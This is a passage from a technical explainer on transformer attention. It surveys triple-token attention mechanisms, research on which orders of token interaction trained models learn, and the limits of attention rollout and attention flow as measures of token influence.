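where $f$, $g$ and $h$ are three learned projections of each token. This is still enough for triple matching. The expression $-(x_i + x_j + x_l - M)^2$ is largest when the three numbers add up to $M$, and multiplying it out gives only terms with one or two of the numbers. The exponential of the score is a product of three factors, one for each pair, so a computer can sum over all $j$ and $l$ by multiplying matrices. The running time therefore depends on the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best upper bound known to Kozachinskiy and colleagues was 2.372. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas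 Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For 10,000 tokens, $n^{9/4}$ is $10^9$, only ten times the number of pairs. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large for fast multiplication methods.

Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-Attention*, describe a general family that includes all these mechanisms. Each member has a polynomial that specifies which tokens the layer compares. The most practical members are those they call tree-attention, in which the comparisons form no closed loop. For three tokens, this means dropping the last term of the Strassen score:

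| Mechanism | Comparisons in the score | Time for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | $i$ with $j$ | $n^2$ |
| Tree-attention | $i$ with $j$, $j$ with $l$ | $n^2$ |
| Strassen attention | $i$ with $j$, $j$ with $l$, $l$ with $i$ | $n^{9/4}$ |
| Third-order attention | all three at once | $n^3$ |

Tree-attention is fast because it can sum over $l$ for every $j$, then over $j$ for every $i$. With longer chains of comparisons, it can compose any fixed number of functions in one layer. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that third-order and Strassen attention can't compose even three functions without very many heads. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, every member of the family whose comparisons don't form a tree takes more than quadratic time to compute exactly.

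In the main experiment, three models were trained to compose two functions. One layer of ordinary attention failed, while one layer of tree-attention and two layers of ordinary attention succeeded. Tree-attention needed far fewer passes through the training data but took about 1.3 times as long to run as ordinary attention. It reached higher accuracy after the same amount of training on COGS, a test of how well models combine familiar words and structures in new sentences.

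Nexus, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, keeps the score pairwise but computes the queries and keys with attention of their own:

$$\tilde{Q} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QQ^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) Q, \qquad \tilde{K} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{KK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) K$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ contain the ordinary queries and keys of all tokens. The outer attention compares $\tilde{Q}$ with $\tilde{K}$, which already combine information from several tokens. This resembles Q- and K-composition, but within a single layer. The paper reports better results than standard transformers on several benchmarks, and improved mathematical reasoning when the mechanism is added to existing Qwen2.5 models. Its formula gives three attention computations for one level of nesting and seven for two, yet it estimates that two levels roughly double the compute needed for attention.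 Ustaomeroglu and Qu support their HyperAttention module, which handles groups of three or more tokens, mainly with theory and preliminary experiments.

### Is depth enough?

Most of the one-layer failures disappear with a second layer, and language models have dozens. Adding a layer also takes less computation than using third-order attention. For 10,000 tokens, a third-order head computes as many scores as 10,000 ordinary heads, which would be justified only if a model needed triples very often. Tree-attention is faster than third-order attention because it performs two attention steps in sequence, much as two stacked layers do. The main difference is that it applies one softmax to all pairs of $j$ and $l$, so a good match between $j$ and $l$ also increases the weight on $j$. Two ordinary layers can also learn function composition, but tree-attention learned it faster in experiments.

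The case for layers that compare triples is stronger when the data can't be broken down into pairs. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) tested a version of triple matching, where models decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of $M$. Ordinary attention lagged behind third-order attention and triangle multiplication, a method that stores a vector for every pair of tokens, even as data and layers were added. This result fits the conjecture that depth doesn't remove the difficulty, but a model can also fail because training doesn't find a solution that exists. For ordinary text, there is no known comparable task where deep transformers fail because they score tokens in pairs.

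## Which orders of interaction do trained transformers learn?

It is hard to tell from a standard transformer whether modeling ordinary text requires interactions among many tokens. Even one softmax layer can make all the tokens it reads interact, so removing layers doesn't clearly limit the order of interaction. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a simpler model whose depth does limit the order, and uses it to study what ordinary transformers learn and when.

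### Fixed weights and squaring

The simpler model uses factored attention, in which the attention weights are learned numbers that stay the same for every text. Each pair of positions has its own weight, and there are no queries or keys. The model learns by predicting a masked token from the tokens on both sides. If $i$ is the masked position and $s_j$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token at position $j$, one layer gives the logits

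$$h_i = \sum_{j \ne i} A_{ij}\, V s_j$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix. Each term contains one visible token. Rende and colleagues also count the masked token, so they call this a two-token interaction. Their orders are therefore one higher than the number of input tokens in a term of the output.

Since a stack of such layers would amount to a single one, the model squares every entry of the first layer's output before the second layer reads it, and a skip connection adds the original token:

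$$h_i = \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, V^{(2)} \Big[\, s_j + \Big(\sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\, V^{(1)} s_k\Big)^{2}\, \Big]$$

Multiplying out the square gives products of two visible tokens, at positions $k$ and $l$. Apart from the value matrices, the coefficient of each product is

$$J_{ikl} = \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, A^{(1)}_{jk}\, A^{(1)}_{jl}$$

The first layer brings tokens $k$ and $l$ together at position $j$, and the second layer moves their product to $i$. With the running example's two attention matrices and position 3 masked, the coefficient for tokens 1 and 2 is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.12. It would be zero without the squaring. (The paper's formula for this coefficient has $k$ in place of $l$ in the last factor, but a later equation has the correct form.)

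Each further layer squares once more, which doubles the largest number of visible tokens in a term. With $n$ layers, the order is at most $2^{n-1}+1$:

| Layers | Most visible tokens in a term | Order, counting the masked token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 32 | 33 |

### Learning a four-token interaction

Rende and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data in which tokens interact only in groups of four. They drew 25,600 sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10 and trained models with one, two and three layers. For comparison, they calculated how well two-token or three-token interactions alone could predict the data.

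The one-layer model matched the loss of the best two-token fit, and the two-layer model matched that of the best three-token fit. The three-layer model recovered the full distribution, as the formula predicts. During training, its loss plateaued twice, first at the level of the best two-token fit and then at that of the best three-token fit.

The layers also changed one after another, starting with the last. A simplified version of the two-layer model, in which each token is a single number, suggests why. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional both to a second-layer weight and to the first layer's output. If all weights start near zero, both factors are tiny and the first layer barely changes. The skip connection gives the second layer direct access to the tokens, so it can learn the two-token part without the first layer. The first layer starts to matter once what remains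 to be learned is what the two-token part doesn't explain.

### Copies of real text with a limited order

For real text, nobody knows the true interactions. Rende and colleagues therefore made copies of a dataset, which they call clones, that keep only interactions up to a certain order:

1. They trained factored models with two, four and six layers on the text, which limits the order to 3, 9 and 33.
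2. They took passages from the test set and let a factored model replace one token at a time, accepting or rejecting each change by a standard sampling rule. After 20 passes over each passage, they kept the result as the clone.
3. They trained an ordinary transformer on the original text and measured its loss on each clone as training went on.

When the loss on a low-order clone stops falling but the loss on a high-order clone keeps falling, the transformer must be learning something that the low-order clone lacks. The clones are far from fluent, and one from a two-layer model contains the words "hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

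The first ordinary transformer had four BERT-like blocks and learned to fill in masked tokens in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For about the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), its losses on the clones stayed close together. The losses on the low-order clones levelled off after about 60 epochs, while the loss on the high-order clone kept falling.

The same pattern appeared on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss on the order-3 clone hardly changed after 10,000 training steps, and the loss on the order-9 clone levelled off at around 30,000. The loss on the order-33 clone was still falling at the end of training. A two-layer GPT model that predicted the next token stopped improving on low-order clones within 500 steps, but continued to improve on high-order ones.

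These experiments are good evidence that small transformers learn simpler interactions first, but weaker evidence about the exact orders. A six-layer factored model also predicts the original text better than a two-layer one, so its clone resembles real text more closely in every respect. Further progress on that clone could come from interactions among 10 tokens or among 30. The factored models also include layer normalisation, added to keep training stable, which can let more tokens interact than the stated limit allows. Because each clone began as real text, traces of the original may remain, although losses after 70 passes were similar to those after 20.

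The method would also be difficult to apply to large language models. The WikiText experiment used a vocabulary of 500 tokens and passages of 64 tokens, and the TinyStories experiment used a vocabulary of 10,000 and passages of 128. Because each weight in factored attention applies to two fixed positions, the model would have to learn a rule such as induction separately for every arrangement of the matching tokens. A loss curve on clones shows when a model learns something, but not which groups of tokens the trained model uses on a given text.

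### Finding the groups that matter

To find such groups, researchers can mask parts of an input and record how the output changes, but a long input has too many combinations to test them all. With 100 words, there are about 75 million groups of five and $2^{100}$ ways to choose which words to mask. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) showed how to search inputs of up to about 1,000 parts without trying every group.

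Their method, the Spectral Explainer (SPEX), writes the output as a sum over groups of inputs:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of masked inputs and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of group $T$. This expansion into products of +1s and −1s is called a Fourier transform. Kang and colleagues prefer it to the Möbius formula because small errors in the output stay small in the coefficients, whereas the Möbius formula can magnify them by a factor of 2 for every token in the group.

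SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It finds the large ones as follows:

1. Choose 256 masks by a rule that sorts all possible groups into 256 bins. Transforming the 256 outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. To identify the group behind a large sum, repeat the measurement with certain inputs switched between masked and unmasked in every mask. The coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the switched inputs. For the pair "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone reverses the sign, while switching both words leaves it unchanged.
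3. Read the pattern of signs as a message in an error-correcting code, which identifies the group even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
4. Subtract the coefficient from all the measurements it affects, and search again.

For a text of 100 words, SPEX sorts the groups in three ways and uses 41 versions of each set of masks. This takes 31,488 runs of the model, which is a lot for one explanation but far fewer than the $2^{100}$ runs needed to try every possible mask.

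The large coefficients usually belonged to groups of fewer than five inputs, and Kang and colleagues set the code accordingly. It is certain to identify a group only if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX is therefore likely to miss larger groups and can't show that they are absent.

Some of the groups SPEX found are easy to interpret. In a text of 128 sentences from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the strongest three-way interaction involved exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another test, GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92% of the time on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that counted against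 the correct answer, which suggests that the model was relying on its memory of the original puzzle.

### How much do single-token effects leave out?

Kang and colleagues measured how well different explanations predict a model's output when a random selection of inputs is masked. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Their tests covered film reviews, HotpotQA, and DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The inputs were words for the reviews and DROP, and whole sentences for HotpotQA. The table compares SPEX with fits that include all groups up to a certain size, where these were feasible to compute:

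| Text | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fours | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | – | – | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | – | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

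In short reviews, single words explain most of the variation and pairs explain most of the rest. In the short HotpotQA texts, single sentences explain well under half of the variation. Pairs bring the largest improvement, but triples and groups of four still add a noticeable amount.

Even these figures overstate how independently single inputs act. In a three-token AND, no token has any effect without the other two. Yet if each token is masked half the time, a sum of single-token effects still scores 3/7, or 0.43, because each token's presence makes it more likely that all three are there. Adding pairs raises the score to 0.86. A score of 0.62 for long reviews therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the model's response comes from words acting alone.

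The numbers also depend on what is treated as a single input. When each input is a sentence, an interaction between two sentences may involve many tokens, and interactions within a sentence aren't counted. Random masking removes about half of the text, so the scores describe how a model responds to badly damaged inputs. For long texts, SPEX leaves between a quarter and a half of the variation unexplained. Some of that could come from larger groups, and some from the many small coefficients that SPEX ignores.

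### Fewer runs, and a pattern among the groups

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed only about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX because they used a regularity in its results. When a group has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. They checked, for example, whether the three pairs inside a group of three were also among the strongest interactions. In film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of such subsets were.

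ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from which inputs are masked, then extracts the interactions from the trees. A tree that checks for "never" and then for "fails" represents an interaction between those two words, and a further check extends it to three. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. Across four datasets, the predictions were roughly 15–25% better than those based on single-input effects, and the single-input predictions stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Decision trees are less reliable when a group of inputs matters but its subsets don't.

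The pattern among subsets may come partly from the mathematics. In the Fourier version, a three-token AND has equal coefficients for the triple, every pair and every single token. A model that used only such ANDs would therefore show a perfect hierarchy, even though no single token or pair would have any effect alone.

Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as the inputs and switched them off in different combinations. They examined three layers each at the beginning, middle and end of Llama-3.1-8B. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the effect on accuracy in the later layers.

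ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX, also relies on decision trees but extracts the interactions much faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report that it had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. ProxySHAP can also use the original model's outputs to correct the trees' errors, but this works poorly for larger groups of inputs. For $n$ inputs and interactions of order $k \ge 2$, the bound on the correction's variance grows as $n^{k-1}$, so with 100 inputs, each additional member of the group raises the bound a hundredfold. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

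### Are the larger interactions real?

Another line of research describes a model's output with AND interactions, which take effect when all the words in a group are present, and OR interactions, which need only one of them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "laws", "of" and "motion", which together make a model more likely to continue with "acceleration". A prompt typically has between 50 and 150 such interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3–5% of all possible interactions closely reproduce a model's outputs for every way of masking the chosen words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds similarly few strong interactions in models including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. However, its claim that very large groups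 play little part is an assumption of the theory, not a measured result.

Zhang and colleagues measured how the interactions are distributed by order as Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters went through fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The interactions that survived were mostly between a few words, tended to support the correct output, and often appeared in a second model too. Those that fine-tuning removed or added involved more words and seldom appeared in the second model. About half of the removed ones raised the score and half lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled out, and Zhang and colleagues regard them as noise.

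The larger interactions rarely carry over to other models, which supports this view. Their cancellation is less convincing evidence. A softmax produces interactions that alternate in sign among tokens with equal scores, and these also largely cancel out on the full text, but they accurately describe how a head responds when some tokens are missing.

Results for high orders can also change when researchers repeat the measurement. In *ORBIT-FMIB*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-2, a transformer trained on protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words. Using experimental data on a protein with changes at four positions, they estimated how strongly each layer's vectors reflect the measured interactions of each order. In the first run, the final layer retained 96–97% of the peak strength for single positions and pairs, 91% for triples and 81% for the four-way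 interaction.

They then repeated the whole analysis with the same code and data. This time the four-way figure was between 92% and 96%, depending on how they evaluated the results. The higher orders were still slightly behind the lower ones in two of the three evaluations, and slightly ahead in the third. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues conclude that it remains open whether ESM-2 loses higher-order information in its later layers.

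## Can the product of the attention matrices be read as influence?

People who read attention maps usually want one score per input token. A single map above the first layer can't provide these scores, because its columns stand for positions whose vectors already mix several tokens. Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers traces the weights back to the input tokens. Whether the result measures influence depends on how much the tokens mix and on what the multiplication leaves out.

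### How much of its own token does a position keep?

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how tokens mix in BERT, a 12-layer language model without a causal mask. For each position and layer, they calculated how strongly the vector there responds to a small change in each input embedding. They then divided each response by the sum over all tokens to get each token's share of the total.

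| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts had 58 tokens on average, so an even split would give each token about 1.7%. A position's own token therefore usually remains the largest single contributor, but by the last layer almost 90% of the total comes from other tokens, mostly close neighbours.

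The original tokens were still easy to recognise. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a last-layer vector back into an input embedding, and picked the closest token in the same text. They found the right token 93% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a small component is enough to identify a token if the rest of the mixture doesn't obscure it. But we learn little about where most of a vector's content came from by labelling it "the vector for *cabinets*".

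### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods for turning attention between positions into attention to input tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $A^{(l)}$.
2. Average this matrix with the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection: $R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(l)}\right)$.
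3. Multiply the results, with the last layer on the left: $R^{(L)} \cdots R^{(1)}$. Row $i$ of the product gives the scores of all input tokens for position $i$.

In the running example, rollout gives the three tokens scores of (0.22, 0.39, 0.39) at position 3. The product without skip connections was (0.68, 0.26, 0.06), so including them moves token 1 from first place to last. The rollout scores are the sum over the four paths, (0.88, 1.56, 1.56), divided by 4, so rollout weights the four paths equally. This would be right if every OV circuit copied vectors unchanged.

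The half-and-half split in step 2 is an assumption. More generally, one can write $R^{(l)} = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A^{(l)}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the attention layer relative to the skip connection. The scores at position 3 then change as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
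| 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A value of 0.75 corresponds to the earlier case where the OV circuits triple the vectors they copy, so we can't tell from the attention matrices alone which row is right.

The second method, attention flow, treats the same averaged matrices as a network of pipes, with each weight as the capacity of one pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position. Each route can carry only its smallest weight, instead of the product of its weights. In the running example, the three routes between token 1 and position 3 can carry 0.05, 0.35 and 0.05, which gives a score of 0.45. Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.65 and 0.60. These scores don't sum to 1 because the method calculates each one as if the other tokens were not using the pipes.

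In deeper models, several routes can share a pipe, so we can't simply add their capacities and need a maximum-flow algorithm instead. This takes a lot of computation. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation for attention flow by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

### The first tests

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". The model was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table compares these ablation scores with the attention scores of the position that the model uses for its answer, as average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

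| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with the ablation scores far better than raw attention does. However, raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as the two methods, with a correlation of 0.69. Its columns stand for single tokens, so for this task the first layer alone would have given a ranking of similar quality. The experiment shows that last-layer attention is a poor guide to influence, but it is weaker evidence that multiplying the layers is necessary.

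The advantage was smaller when input gradients served as the standard, with last-layer correlations of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Gradients are not a perfect standard either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even so, the DistilBERT correlation of 0.13 for rollout is low enough that rollout and gradients would usually rank the words of a review quite differently.

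### Why do the rows become alike?

Rollout has a further problem in deep models, since multiplying attention matrices makes their rows more alike. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how different the rows of a matrix $P$ still are:

$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \left| P_{ij} - P_{kj} \right|$$

The coefficient equals 1 if some two positions draw on entirely different tokens, and 0 if all rows are identical. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, so adding layers never increases it. In the running example, each attention matrix has a coefficient of 0.9, but their product has a coefficient of 0.32. With the half-and-half split, the product's coefficient is 0.78.

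Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this in transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. Each variable is a token, and there is no causal mask.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient of the rollout |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

With 20 layers, rollout gives nearly the same scores for every position. Yet the 20-layer and 3-layer models both explained 69% of the variance in age. The convergence of the rows therefore doesn't indicate that the deeper models lost information they needed.

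Much of this decline probably comes from rollout's assumption of a half-and-half split between attention and the identity matrix. From 3 to 20 layers, the coefficient fell by a factor of almost exactly 2 per layer. The split would halve each difference between positions at every layer if the rows of each attention matrix were identical, because only the identity part would then preserve those differences. A smaller $\lambda$ would make the rows converge more slowly for the same attention matrices.

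Identical rows can still favour some tokens over others. In the trained models, the common row was much less even than in models with random weights, so it reflected something the models had learned. On average, three to five of its top six variables were also in the top six of a gradient-based attribution method. But across all 72 variables, the two rankings had a correlation close to zero.

Dong and colleagues proved that vectors converge in attention without skip connections or MLPs. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. The convergence of rollout resembles it, but in a real model, skip connections and MLPs can keep the vectors different, while the rows of the rollout matrix still converge because rollout gives every layer the same fixed weight.

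### Why do early tokens collect the weight?

With a causal mask, position 1 can attend only to itself, so the first row of the product is always (1, 0, 0, …). The rows can then become identical only if every position puts all its weight on token 1. Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that both their methods would be biased towards early tokens in models with such a mask, and suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

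Counting the routes shows how strong this tendency is. With $L$ layers, content from position $k$ can reach position $i$ by $\binom{i-k+L-1}{L-1}$ different sequences of positions. In a 12-layer model with 100 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ routes to the last position from the first token, 12 from the second-to-last token, and one from the last token itself.

For the simplest case, in which every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived exact formulas. For the last of $n$ positions, they give token 1 a score of

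$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} (-1)^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{m-1} \left(1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda}{m}\right)^{L}$$

With 10 tokens and 12 layers, this is 99.8% without skip connections and 85% with the half-and-half split. The calculation uses no text, so a high rollout score for token 1 is not evidence that the token matters.

Uneven attention eventually leads to the same result. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in causal attention without skip connections, token 1's share in the product approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. They assume that the learned matrices stay within fixed limits, so that no permitted attention weight falls below some small positive number $\varepsilon$. Each layer then moves at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight to token 1, where it stays. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens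 slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If every position, including the first $K$, can attend to all of the first $K$ tokens, the combined share of those $K$ tokens approaches 1 instead.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work in the opposite direction. One common method, ALiBi, subtracts $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that the product of $t+1$ layers then gives a token at distance $x$ a weight roughly proportional to

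$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of routes, which grows with distance, while the second factor shrinks. With 12 layers and $m = 0.5$, the expression is largest about 17 tokens back, even though each layer on its own gives the nearest token the most weight.

This bias also affects what models do. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only models to retrieve a label from a list in which the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. When two identical items had different labels, the models tended to do better if the correct one came earlier, and adding layers strengthened this preference. So the count of routes captures something about influence, but by itself it predicts that the first token will have all the influence, which doesn't happen in large language models.

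### Attention sinks

Many heads make the problem worse by attending heavily to the first token, whatever it is. A token that receives much attention but contributes little content is usually called an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, explains that early tokens are the most stable candidates in causal models because they are the only ones that every position can attend to.

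Multiplying the matrices makes even a moderate bias toward one token extreme. Suppose the first token is an attention sink that receives 80% of every later position's attention in each layer. With the half-and-half split, 60% of the weight on other tokens survives each layer, so only 0.2% remains after 12 layers, and rollout assigns the other 99.8% to the first token.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes evidence that sink tokens have small value vectors, so attending to them may change little. Sinks may also be useful, because a head that attends to one mixes the other tokens less. Rollout can't account for the small value vectors because it multiplies only the attention weights.

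Brunner and colleagues found a related effect in BERT. A head averages value vectors with only 64 components, so in a text of more than 65 tokens, some changes to its attention weights generally have no effect on its output. They calculated which part of the weights has no effect and removed it. In the middle layers, BERT appears to attend strongly to the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared after the correction.

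The causes of sinks seem to vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's first-token sink to a bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink, but other models have sinks without some of these components. Wu and colleagues point out that sinks appear at the positions where their theorems predict that weight will accumulate, such as the whole initial group when every position can attend to it. However, their theorems concern the product over many layers, while a sink is a high weight in a single layer, so they don't explain how individual heads come to put high weight on these positions.

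### Sorting the paths by length

If long products mainly reflect sinks, shorter ones may be more informative. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, split rollout by the number of attention layers on each path. They call this number the order, but it is a path length and not the number of interacting tokens. The first-order map is the average of all layers' attention matrices. The second-order map averages the products of all pairs of layers, and so on. At position 3 in the running example, the maps are:

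| Attention layers on the path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Weight in rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1/4 |

Rollout over $N$ layers gives the map for paths through $k$ attention layers a weight of $\binom{N}{k}/2^N$. In a 32-layer model, paths through three or fewer attention layers together account for about one millionth of the total weight. Rollout therefore consists almost entirely of long products, where Liang and colleagues saw the strongest sinks.

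They tested how much the maps reveal about a sentence by training a separate network to work out its grammar from a map alone. The table shows the percentage of words for which this network identified the correct grammatical parent, such as the verb for its subject:

| Map | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 50.5 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| First order | 63.6 | 63.0 | 81.3 |
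| Second order | 60.6 | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Third order | 55.2 | 51.0 | 66.4 |

In another test, an image classifier learned to recognise texts from the maps of several models, then tried to identify the same texts from the maps of a new model. With Qwen2-1.5B as the new model, accuracy was 28% with full rollout, 53% at the first order and 77% at the third. With ELECTRA-base, which has no causal mask, accuracy was 14% with full rollout, 95% at the first order and 58% at the third. The classifier therefore identified texts more accurately from shorter paths than from the full product in both models, but no single path length was best for both.

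These tests measure what one can learn about a text from its maps, not influence on the output. The first-order map also ignores information that reaches a position through intermediate positions. In the running example, it gives token 1 a score of only 0.10 and omits the route from token 1 through token 2 to token 3.

### The product as a limit on influence

There is a mathematical link between the product and influence, but it works in only one direction. Take a model with one head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation, and freeze its attention. The effect of a small change in token $k$ on the final vector at position $i$ is then the sum over all paths of a product of attention weights and a product of OV circuits. If no OV circuit lengthens a vector by more than a factor of $c$, the size of this effect is at most

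$$\left[\left(I + cA^{(L)}\right) \cdots \left(I + cA^{(1)}\right)\right]_{ik}$$

For $c = 1$, the bound equals the rollout score multiplied by $2^L$. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) gives a similar bound, also a sum over weighted paths.

A low bound means little can reach position $i$ from token $k$ through the value vectors. A high bound doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the OV circuits may shrink the content or different paths may cancel out. The bound also excludes any effect a token has by changing the attention weights.

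The induction example shows that rollout scores can be misleading. The text was a start marker followed by A B C A, and the induction head attended from the final A to B. Rollout gives the first A, B, C and the final A scores of about 0.25 each, but replacing C with an unrelated token would not change the induction head's prediction. C gets its score because the previous-token head copies it to the final position, where the induction head does not use it.

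### What rollout can still be used for

Biccari and colleagues defend rollout as a description of how attention passes weight between positions, without claiming that it explains the output. On this view, omitting the OV circuits and MLPs limits rollout's scope but is not an error. The description still depends on the weight given to the skip connections, and a recent study tested how much this choice matters.

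Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured $\lambda$ in each layer instead of setting it to one half. They compared the lengths of the vectors before and after the attention layer and the length of its update:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x^{\text{new}} \rVert + \lVert \text{update} \rVert - \lVert x^{\text{old}} \rVert}{2\, \lVert x^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

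Each length is calculated over the vectors at all positions together. The value is near 0 when the update is very small and near 1 when it is much larger than the old vectors.

They then predicted how strongly tokens at each position influence the next-token prediction, averaged over many texts. The ten models had between 3 and 176 billion parameters, and the standard was the average gradient at each position. The error is the distance by which one would have to move the predicted influence, on average, to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length:

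| Treatment of the skip connection | Average error |
|---|---|
| Left out ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.62 |
| Half and half ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

In a text of 256 tokens, the half-and-half split misplaces influence by about 150 positions on average, compared with about 23 for the measured values. The measured values also reproduce the typical U-shape, in which the first and last tokens have more influence than those in the middle. In theory, the first token eventually takes over if the sum of the $\lambda$ values grows without limit as layers are added, as it must with any fixed positive $\lambda$, but not if the sum stays finite.

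This is strong evidence that a corrected product can describe the average influence of positions, but it doesn't show that the product can identify the important words in a particular text. For the models that use ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and still obtained accurate predictions, so they validated only the part of rollout that would be the same for every text. For the other models, they also adjusted the attention matrices to account for the values and output matrices.

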